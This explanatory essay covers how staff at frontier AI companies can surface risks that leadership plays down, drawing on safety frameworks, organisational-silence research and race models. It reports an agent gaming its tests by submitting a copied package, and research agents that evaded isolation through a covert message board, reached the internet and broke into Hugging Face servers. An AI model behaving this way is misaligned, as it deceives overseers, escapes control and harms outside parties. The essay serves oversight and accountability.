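# How staff and executives at AI companies can surface known risks that leadership plays down

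## AI companies, their known risks and who decides

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees test new models, watch how the models behave and read complaints from users, so they often learn of a danger well before anyone outside. The company's leaders largely determine what the public, regulators and even the board hear about that danger, and they also have investors, customers and competitors to think about. They may describe a risk in milder terms than the staff who found it would use, mention it late or leave it out. An employee or executive who thinks this has happened can go to a manager, a hotline, a staff meeting, the board or a regulator. Which of these is worth trying depends on who already knows of the risk and who has the power to act on it.

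### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives outsiders a rough comparison of AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. They also sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged these into six domain grades and an overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The five companies named above scored as follows.

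| Company | Overall (score) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |

(The institute's own text gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28.)

These grades deserve some caution. The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies publish, and it assumes that official reports are truthful because it has no way to check them. A low mark may therefore mean that a company is careless or only that it is secretive, and staff at a company with a high mark may still know something damaging. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until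 scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company might decline to endorse it for reasons that have little to do with how well it handles risk. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the most serious incident of that summer.

### What staff see first

Before a release, staff look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would let someone, or the model acting alone, cause serious harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons, hack, or improve AI itself. Early on, only insiders can run such tests, because only they have the model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its new model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

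Models also do things that their developers never asked for and tried to prevent. A common form is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Researchers can often catch it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) assigned to recreate a software package. It found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and submitted the copy. When researchers reviewed the company's existing logs, they found that elaborate cheating had become more frequent during a training run.

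Companies learn about harm to users through other channels, such as support tickets and reviews of platform activity. The Future of Life Institute lists wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Procedures that companies designed for catastrophes are poorly suited to harms like these. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Harm that affects users one at a time will rarely meet either threshold, so an employee who worries about suicidal users will probably have to raise the concern elsewhere.

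### Safety frameworks and unreleased models

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it would open an unprecedented one. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, for its hacking ability. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that the thresholds rarely contain numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger protection. Several companies have also weakened earlier pledges to pause. Even a vague framework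 gives a worried employee something in writing to hold the company to.

Companies use many models in-house before releasing them, and some they never release. Such a model may not have completed its safety and alignment training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and it may run without the protections that surround a commercial product. In one hacking test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Outsiders review little of this internal use. Only OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute how its external testing relates to internal deployment. It said external testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI also says its legal-compliance framework applies to internal deployment only "in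 some cases". It has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), that four outside groups would begin assessing its models and safeguards from within the company. Where no such arrangement exists, employees are almost the only people who can report on an unreleased model.

### Who can stop a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework describes the company's decision process step by step. A safety researcher runs the tests. The results, along with any observations that affect their interpretation, go into a Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report covers the planned protections and the remaining risk. Neither the researcher nor the team lead can stop the release, but someone at their level has to judge which observations to include, and a doubt left out of the report won't reach anyone higher up through this process.

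Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or recommend better safeguards if it finds the existing ones too weak. It cannot block the final decision, which the chief executive or a designee makes. They may decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

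So the chief executive and the board have the power to stop a release, but the board can use it only if it learns of a decision it might want to reverse. Employees have some ways around the reporting chain. They can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group. One argument for keeping that power is that safety reviewers can be wrong, and it helps to have one identifiable person who answers for the decision. This argument is weaker when the person who can overrule the reviewers also picks them.

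A fairly junior employee may be able to halt a training run or a test but have no say over a release. Since August 2026, OpenAI has expected the researchers and engineers who respond to its most severe automated alerts to pause the activity themselves, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Elsewhere the chain is harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with a Responsible Scaling Officer and with outside reviews of its risk reports. At Google DeepMind they could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. They found no board power over deployment in Meta's framework, and no defined decision-maker at all in xAI's. (A board's general legal powers are another question, and a framework need not mention them.)

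Even OpenAI's chain may have changed by now. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders are unlikely to find out whether anyone listens to the team if they cannot confirm that it exists.

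### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's tests, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI says a research model it never meant to release was mainly responsible. Many agents running on this model were working separately on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. But in May, agents in training had discovered that they could use Artifactory, a tool for installing software, to leave each other notes and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the tool. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 10 July,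 while searching for answers to tasks they could not solve, they found exposed Hugging Face login credentials. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff connected it to the attack the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July.

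### The knowledge gap

A knowledge gap is a difference between what people inside a company have good evidence for and what the company tells outsiders or its own board. It takes several forms, which call for different remedies.

A company may withhold evidence altogether. This is the hardest form of playing down a risk to prove from outside, because if it succeeds, outsiders have nothing to find. Withholding is also sometimes justified. OpenAI reserves the right to redact its published results to protect intellectual property or safety, and no company should publish instructions for a working cyberattack. But that hardly justifies keeping the evidence from the company's own board.

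Leaders may also soften the evidence in public, with statements that are accurate but incomplete and more reassuring than the staff's findings. The Future of Life Institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring messages diverge from how the companies do business and what they say about legislation. This is only suggestive evidence of softening, because the reviewers compared public statements with public conduct. Establishing it would require comparing those statements with what staff had reported.

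Late disclosure is easier to measure, though the length of the delay depends on the starting point. In the Hugging Face case OpenAI went public quickly, two days after its security alert. But the delay was about eight weeks if counted from late May, when a team first saw agents posting messages and getting onto the internet. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the message board or grasp what the communication between agents meant. If so, nobody decided to hide anything, and the warning did not reach those leaders. The public has mainly OpenAI's word for who knew what, because the independent investigators whose report came out alongside the company's examined the models' behaviour. The details took longer still. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune's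 *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave the victim's technical account on 27 July, and OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August. A company can reasonably want to finish an investigation before publishing it, so the eight-week delay is more troubling than the wait for the full report.

In the remaining form, the person with authority hears the warning and goes ahead anyway. This isn't necessarily misconduct, since decision-makers are supposed to weigh warnings against other considerations. It becomes a knowledge gap when the company then leaves the board or the public thinking that nobody objected. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally and to publish the company's own reasoning for a major deployment, but it does not promise to publish the group's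 recommendation.

Leaders of AI companies rarely deny the risk outright. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in protest that month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But the Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of the French company Mistral consistently play down the risk and at times dismiss it, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than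 valid.

Some executives may exaggerate AI's dangers to make their products sound powerful, as some sceptics suspect, and still play down specific risks. A statement about humanity's future carries very little information about a particular model, so a chief executive can talk freely about extinction without mentioning last month's failed safety test. When companies play down risks, they usually do so at this more specific level, or by lobbying for positions that don't match their speeches. The New York legislator Alex Bores made the second complaint in a post on X, Axios reported, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, acknowledged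 that it did not have such a policy at the time and called that "the big issue".

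## Why people inside organisations stop raising and hearing bad news

A knowledge gap can open without anyone deciding to hide something, as may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers have studied such failures for decades, mostly outside AI, in settings such as space flight, banking and ordinary offices. Sometimes staff keep quiet, and sometimes they speak up but the people above them explain the warning away or arrange not to hear it. It helps to know which has happened, because a new hotline won't do much if everybody has already reported the problem.

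### Organisational silence

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) introduced that term for employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. Morrison and Milliken wanted to explain why nearly everyone at some companies keeps quiet, rather than just a few timid people. In their explanation, many managers dislike criticism from subordinates, and some believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves, set up few channels for upward feedback and react badly to criticism. Employees notice, talk to each other and come to believe that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. New employees learn this from colleagues, often before they have a concern of their own. Because managers hear no complaints, they conclude that little is wrong.

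That paper was theoretical. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, then interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable raising problems at work, and 23% said they definitely were not. The subject they most often felt unable to raise was the competence of a colleague or boss. Eight people mentioned ethical or fairness issues.

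Of the 40 interviewees, 12 said they kept quiet because they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 because they feared damaging a relationship, and 10 because they thought speaking would change nothing. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight did not want to get someone else into trouble. A ban on retaliation (punishing someone for raising a concern) therefore addresses a fear that fewer than a quarter of them mentioned. No company can forbid colleagues to think of someone as difficult. Interviewees expected colleagues to trust and cooperate less with a person who had that reputation. The person's work would then suffer, which would seem to confirm the label.

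The study was small, and its interviewees were fairly young part-time business students at one American university who had volunteered for a study about speaking up. One instance is enough to answer yes to a "Have you ever" question, so the 85% doesn't show how often concerns go unspoken. But other evidence also suggests that people hold back at work. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* mentions an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In later work summarised by NYU Stern, Morrison and other colleagues ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys and found that people who feel powerless withhold more. The effect was much weaker where people thought their supervisor was open to input, which suggests that individual managers can reduce silence even in a hierarchical company.

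### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Engineers had discussed the joint in writing for years, and the night before the launch they argued against it, so silence can't be the main explanation for the disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which is the source of the phrase "normalisation of deviance". It means that people gradually accept a known departure from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

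The space shuttle's boosters came in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Engineers investigated at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the work. They concluded that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and tests showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. So they called the erosion acceptable and kept flying. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. They accepted this too, since the second ring had held. That spring the first ring in another joint failed completely and gas began to erode the second. Marshall imposed a formal restriction on launches, and its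 booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it before every later flight while engineers worked on a better design.

Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it, and officially declared the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then became evidence that the risk was acceptable the next time. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one but was alarming when compared with the original design, which allowed no erosion. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in his appendix to its report that "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong."

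Engineers have to revise their limits as they learn, and hindsight makes any revision before a disaster look foolish. NASA's mistake was moving the limit after seeing each result, without fully understanding what was causing the damage. An AI company could make the same mistake if it released several models that cheat on tests, saw no serious harm and gradually stopped treating the cheating as a reason to delay a release.

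Vaughan's other main idea is structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's ordinary structure prevents people from knowing or understanding what others know. Before each launch, NASA held reviews at four levels, and the presentations became shorter as they moved up. Pages of engineers' doubts might reach the top as a line on a chart stating that the risk was acceptable. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, and a reservation that someone leaves out of OpenAI's Capabilities Report could be lost in the same way.

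On the evening of 27 January, 34 engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference about the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F. The coldest earlier launch, with rings at 53°F, had also shown the worst leakage past a first ring in these joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. Thiokol recommended waiting for 53°F. Mulloy objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the data did not show that cold was to blame. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff asked to confer alone and did so for half an hour, during which two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and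 put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, voted to launch. When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The engineers who argued against launching Challenger in the cold had stronger evidence than they presented. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and among those, temperature seemed to matter little. The commission that investigated the accident later included the undamaged flights. It found damage on three of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder.

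People still disagree about whether the managers broke the rules. The commission criticised Marshall for keeping problems to itself and found that the officials who made the final decision never heard of Thiokol's original recommendation. Vaughan at first suspected misconduct, but concluded that the managers had caused the disaster by following NASA's rules and norms. The waivers that had looked like evasions were a standard NASA procedure with its own paperwork. She also concluded that no rule required Mulloy to report an objection to his superiors once the contractor had withdrawn it. NASA expected engineers to support a recommendation with numbers, and Thiokol's engineers admitted that they could not quantify their concern.

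Boisjoly saw it differently, and told the commission that a contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, whereas that night NASA wanted proof that it was unsafe. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation to launch and had argued that nobody had qualified the boosters for temperatures below 40°F. The two sides partly mean different things by a rule, since reversing the burden of proof may violate a strong professional norm without violating any written procedure. Vaughan's account explains the years of accepted erosion very well, but is less convincing about the last evening, when the people who knew the joint best had made a specific objection and their managers voted without them.

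### Choosing not to know

Unlike NASA's managers, some people avoid looking at the evidence, as a simple economics experiment shows. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous stranger. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave each of them $5. When choosers could see all the payoffs, 74% chose B, the fair option.

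Another group knew that they would get $6 if they chose A and $5 otherwise, but not what the stranger would get. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make A better for both. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of these took A. Of those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, 75% gave up the dollar. Among all choosers whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, 37% chose fairly, half the share with full information. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves, and that ignorance lets them choose selfishly without appearing so.

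Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment under the same title, tested whether people stayed ignorant just because they couldn't be bothered to click. They gave choosers two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that did not, so that knowing and not knowing took equal effort. The result was much the same, with 53% staying ignorant, though the study had only 54 students, half of them choosers. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 published studies and found that 45% of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant, but the rate ranged from 16% to 73%, and some experiments in other settings found no effect. They think inattention may explain a sizable part of this ignorance.

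A larger meta-analysis, *Ignorance by choice* by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, helps separate excuses from inattention. It covers 33,603 decisions. According to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, 55% of participants chose generously when they had the information and 39% when they could avoid it. People who asked for the information were also seven percentage points more generous than people who received it automatically. If ignorance were purely accidental, these two groups should have been equally generous. It seems that some of those who didn't ask would have been generous only if someone had given them the information.

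These are strangers playing for a few dollars, so we can't infer much about executives from the percentages. But a manager who suspects that a test would force a delay can do something similar, by putting the test off or not asking how it went. In an experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to know, and fewer still when they received the information unless they declined it. A chief executive who automatically receives the results of every failed safety test has less room to stay ignorant than one who has to ask for them.

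Dana and his colleagues tried another version in which several people decided together, and the stranger got the fair payment if at least one of them chose it. People were more selfish here too. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that the stranger could infer from a selfish result that everyone in the group had chosen it, so the group had little uncertainty to hide behind. They think a more likely explanation is that each person felt less responsible because someone else could choose the fair payment. Members of a safety panel may be in a similar position, since any one of them could object.

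### Collective denial

People find it easier to keep a convenient belief when everyone around them shares it. In *Groupthink* (2012), the Princeton economist Roland Bénabou models mathematically how this happens among individually rational people. He opens with the 2003 Columbia space shuttle disaster, for which investigators blamed NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking".

In the model, each member of a group decides whether to put effort into a joint project. Effort costs *c*. The project later pays each member

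θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others],

where effort is 0 or 1, θ is the project's value and α is the weight of a member's own effort in their own payoff. Everyone sees the same news. With probability *q* it is good and θ has the high value θ<sub>H</sub>. Otherwise θ has the low value θ<sub>L</sub>, which may be negative, meaning that further effort does harm. A member who sees bad news can face it and stop, or put it out of mind and carry on. While they wait for the result, people enjoy good prospects and dread bad ones, and *s* measures how much these feelings count. Denial therefore buys some hope at the price of a bad decision.

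Bénabou asks what happens to this bargain when other people are in denial. If the project is still worth pursuing after bad news (θ<sub>L</sub> above zero), their effort benefits everyone, which makes the truth easier to bear and gives a member less reason to deny it. If θ<sub>L</sub> is below zero, their effort does damage. A member who accepts the bad news must also accept that colleagues are making things worse, so denial becomes more tempting. Denial therefore spreads when it harms other people, even though no one in the model learns from or imitates anyone else. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

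With enough of this pressure, a group can settle into either general realism or general denial, for some values of *s*. The condition is

(1 − *q*)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>).

The right-hand side is the harm a member suffers from other people's denial. The left-hand side is small when good news was likely from the start, so that it is plausible to keep believing it.

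This example uses a group of five with θ<sub>H</sub> = 10, θ<sub>L</sub> = −10, *q* = 0.8, α = 0.2, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.25, and ignores discounting and any mental effort of denial. The condition holds because 4 is less than 8. After bad news, one member's payoffs are as follows.

| | Faces the news | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The others face it | 0 | −0.5 |
| The others deny it | −10 | −9.5 |

Denial costs this member 3 in either row: 1 for the wasted effort and 2 for the harm it does to them. Only the emotional benefit changes. If the others face the news, a realist has nothing to dread, and a denier looks forward to a payoff of 10, a feeling worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. That is less than 3, so it's better to face the facts. If the others are in denial, they will cost this member 8, and dreading that loss feels like −2. A denier expects 6 on average (an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of −10),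 which feels like 1.5. The difference is 3.5, and now denial is worth it. (The denier in the second row is only 80% confident because people who routinely suppress bad news can't fully trust their own optimism. In the first row, someone who normally faces facts has no such doubt.)

So the same people with the same news can end up either facing it or denying it, and each of them is 9.5 worse off when they all deny it. Habitual denial also spoils good news, because the group can never be quite sure the news was good.

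Bénabou also considers a hierarchy, in which workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's delusions, while their own delusions do the manager little harm, so both realism and denial spread mainly from the top down. He also argues that before any bad news arrives, members of a group are better off if they protect dissenters, because this stops the group from sinking into denial. Once the news is bad, the same people may all prefer not to listen. A promise to welcome criticism, made in a good year, is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do in a crisis, and protections for dissenters are more useful if leaders can't easily withdraw them.

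There is some evidence that people in failing industries believe their own optimism. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues that found managers in the mortgage securitisation business were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. But he acknowledges that nobody had formally studied this kind of motivated belief across a whole firm, and the corporate disasters he describes could have other causes. He also assumes in his model that everyone saw the warning, whereas many people in a large company never do.

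### Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification

People can also keep quiet because they misjudge what their colleagues think. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport introduced the idea in *Students' Attitudes* (1931), a survey at Syracuse University. Many fraternity members there had no objection to admitting students from minorities but believed that their fellow members did. *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, found that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought the average student was. The error persists because people hide their doubts and, although they know their own calm is an act, assume that everyone else's is sincere.

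Company directors can also keep their concerns to themselves. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of American companies for *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005). Directors of poorly performing firms tended to underestimate how many of their fellow directors shared their worries about strategy, which made them less likely to voice those worries.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people who speak in public care about the outcome, their reputation and being true to themselves. One voice rarely changes the outcome, so people usually weigh the damage to their reputation from speaking honestly against the discomfort of pretending. Kuran used this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed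 secure until 1989 and then fell within months, as each new protester made it safer for others to join. He also noticed that people who hide an opinion hide their reasons for it, so newcomers never hear the arguments and the opinion may eventually die out. An engineer who joins an AI company after its staff have stopped mentioning a risk might never find out that anyone worried about it.

Preference falsification often causes pluralistic ignorance, but can occur without it. In the study by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept an issue to themselves said that colleagues knew of it and felt just as uneasy about raising it. They thought that speaking up was risky or pointless, and a survey showing that others agreed with them might not have changed their minds.

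### Telling the mechanisms apart

Few of these mechanisms require bad intent. Normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy can arise among conscientious people who follow procedure. People who falsify their preferences mislead others, but usually to protect themselves. Choosing not to know comes closest to misconduct, since the person suspects what the answer would be. Leaders may still be deliberately deceiving people in a particular case, and ruling that out requires evidence that would look different if they were lying.

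Documents are a good first place to look for the cause. If staff knew of a danger and no one wrote it down or told a manager, the likely cause is organisational silence. If a clear warning weakened in each summary on its way up, the cause is structural secrecy. If people moved a limit each time a result exceeded it, and gave a reasoned justification every time, that suggests normalisation, whereas a sudden unexplained exception looks more like rule-breaking. Evidence of wilful ignorance would be a record that someone cancelled or postponed a test just before it became inconvenient, or that an executive asked not to receive the results.

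When leaders clearly received the warning, their private behaviour helps show whether they believed it. Those who sincerely dismiss a risk tend to invest their own money accordingly, as the mortgage managers did. An executive who reassures the public while quietly selling shares probably believes the warning, although people also sell shares for ordinary reasons.

An organisation can investigate why its staff stay silent by comparing what they say under their own names, what they say anonymously and what they think their colleagues would say. A large difference between named and anonymous answers indicates that people are misrepresenting their views in public, which is called preference falsification. If they also badly underestimate how many colleagues agree with them, this is pluralistic ignorance, and publishing the true figure may be enough to get them talking. If they already know that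 their colleagues agree, they will probably want to see someone else raise a concern safely before they try it themselves.

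## How competition leads a company to accept risks it knows about

Even when staff speak up and their leaders believe them, a company may go ahead because it expects a competitor to do so anyway. This can happen when everyone involved understands the danger, because each company may prefer that all of them slow down but still refuse to slow down alone.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

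A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. The team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, while at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

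Suppose five teams are racing, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, *s*, so each has a one-in-five chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.005 × *s*. But in the fifth of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

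With only two teams, each would have won half the time anyway, so a team loses 0.005 by making the same cut. That loss is larger than the gain at any safety level below 1, so both teams take full precautions. A team with many rivals has less to lose by taking fewer precautions because it will probably lose the race if it doesn't.

Teams' choices also depend on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take more risk to catch up. If all teams' capabilities are known, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. When *e* = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team that is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster. The formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2.

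| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this example, more rivals, more enmity and more information each raise the risk or leave it unchanged. Elsewhere in the model, extra teams can reduce the risk if µ is large, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

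The percentages aren't forecasts, because real companies release many AI systems, learn from accidents and can make agreements with each other, whereas the teams in the model run one race and know exactly how much risk they are taking. The model also covers only information about capability. Knowing that a rival takes precautions might well calm a race, but Armstrong and his colleagues did not examine that. Real companies, like these teams, can still knowingly reach an outcome that none of them likes. In the five-team example, each team's expected payoff is 0.08. It would be 0.20 if they all took full precautions, but any one of them could then gain by taking fewer.

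### When bankruptcy is as bad as catastrophe

A company could have an enmity of 1 for purely financial reasons, without hating its rivals. The researcher Vojta Kovarik argues that a company interested only in money would regard bankruptcy and the end of the world as equally bad, since its owners lose everything either way. If releasing a model now carried a 5% chance of catastrophe and waiting carried a 10% chance of bankruptcy, this company would release the model, although almost anyone else would want it to wait.

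The argument works best for very large harms. A company that causes a smaller accident still has to face lawsuits, customers and regulators, which gives it a financial reason to be careful. Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, its owners lose no more money if the damage grows.

Employees could lose their lives as well as their shares if the company takes these risks, but Kovarik describes several ways it could go ahead even if every employee would rather it didn't. It can pay people enough to overcome their reluctance, or hire people who don't worry about the risk, are too shy to object or can't afford to lose the job. An employee who refuses alone will probably be out of work, while the company suffers a delay and finds a slightly less skilled replacement. A mass refusal would be much more effective, but each person has to trust the others to join in.

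A company can also compartmentalise information so that few people know enough to be alarmed. Kovarik says it could even keep a team that understood the danger, as long as the team stayed isolated and its members left before making friends elsewhere in the company. A shortage of resources might be enough to make them leave. These practices can arise without anyone planning them, because companies whose ordinary habits help profits tend to outlast the others. Kovarik offers these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't claim to know how much each matters at real AI companies.

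An OpenAI employee who replied to Kovarik thought indifference explained more than suppression did. The employee wrote that most people care more about their pay, colleagues and families than about settling deep disagreements at work. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year, which made a common culture hard to maintain. The employee agreed that selection was real but described much of it as self-selection. Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and others leave because they feel stressed or sidelined. The employee could name only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, and called the circumstances complicated.

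Another commenter objected that if a company discourages worried applicants and sidelines worried staff, it has filtered them out, whatever it intended. That seems right about the result, but the remedy still depends on the cause. For example, a rule against retaliation won't keep a researcher who is leaving because the team gets no computing power.

The replies also included a warning that suspicion of this kind can become impossible to refute, because anyone who finds no evidence of one mechanism can propose a subtler one. A company could guard against this by deciding beforehand what to measure, such as whether safety researchers leave sooner than comparable colleagues or how many people outside the testing team see a worrying result.

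### Boeing's 737 MAX

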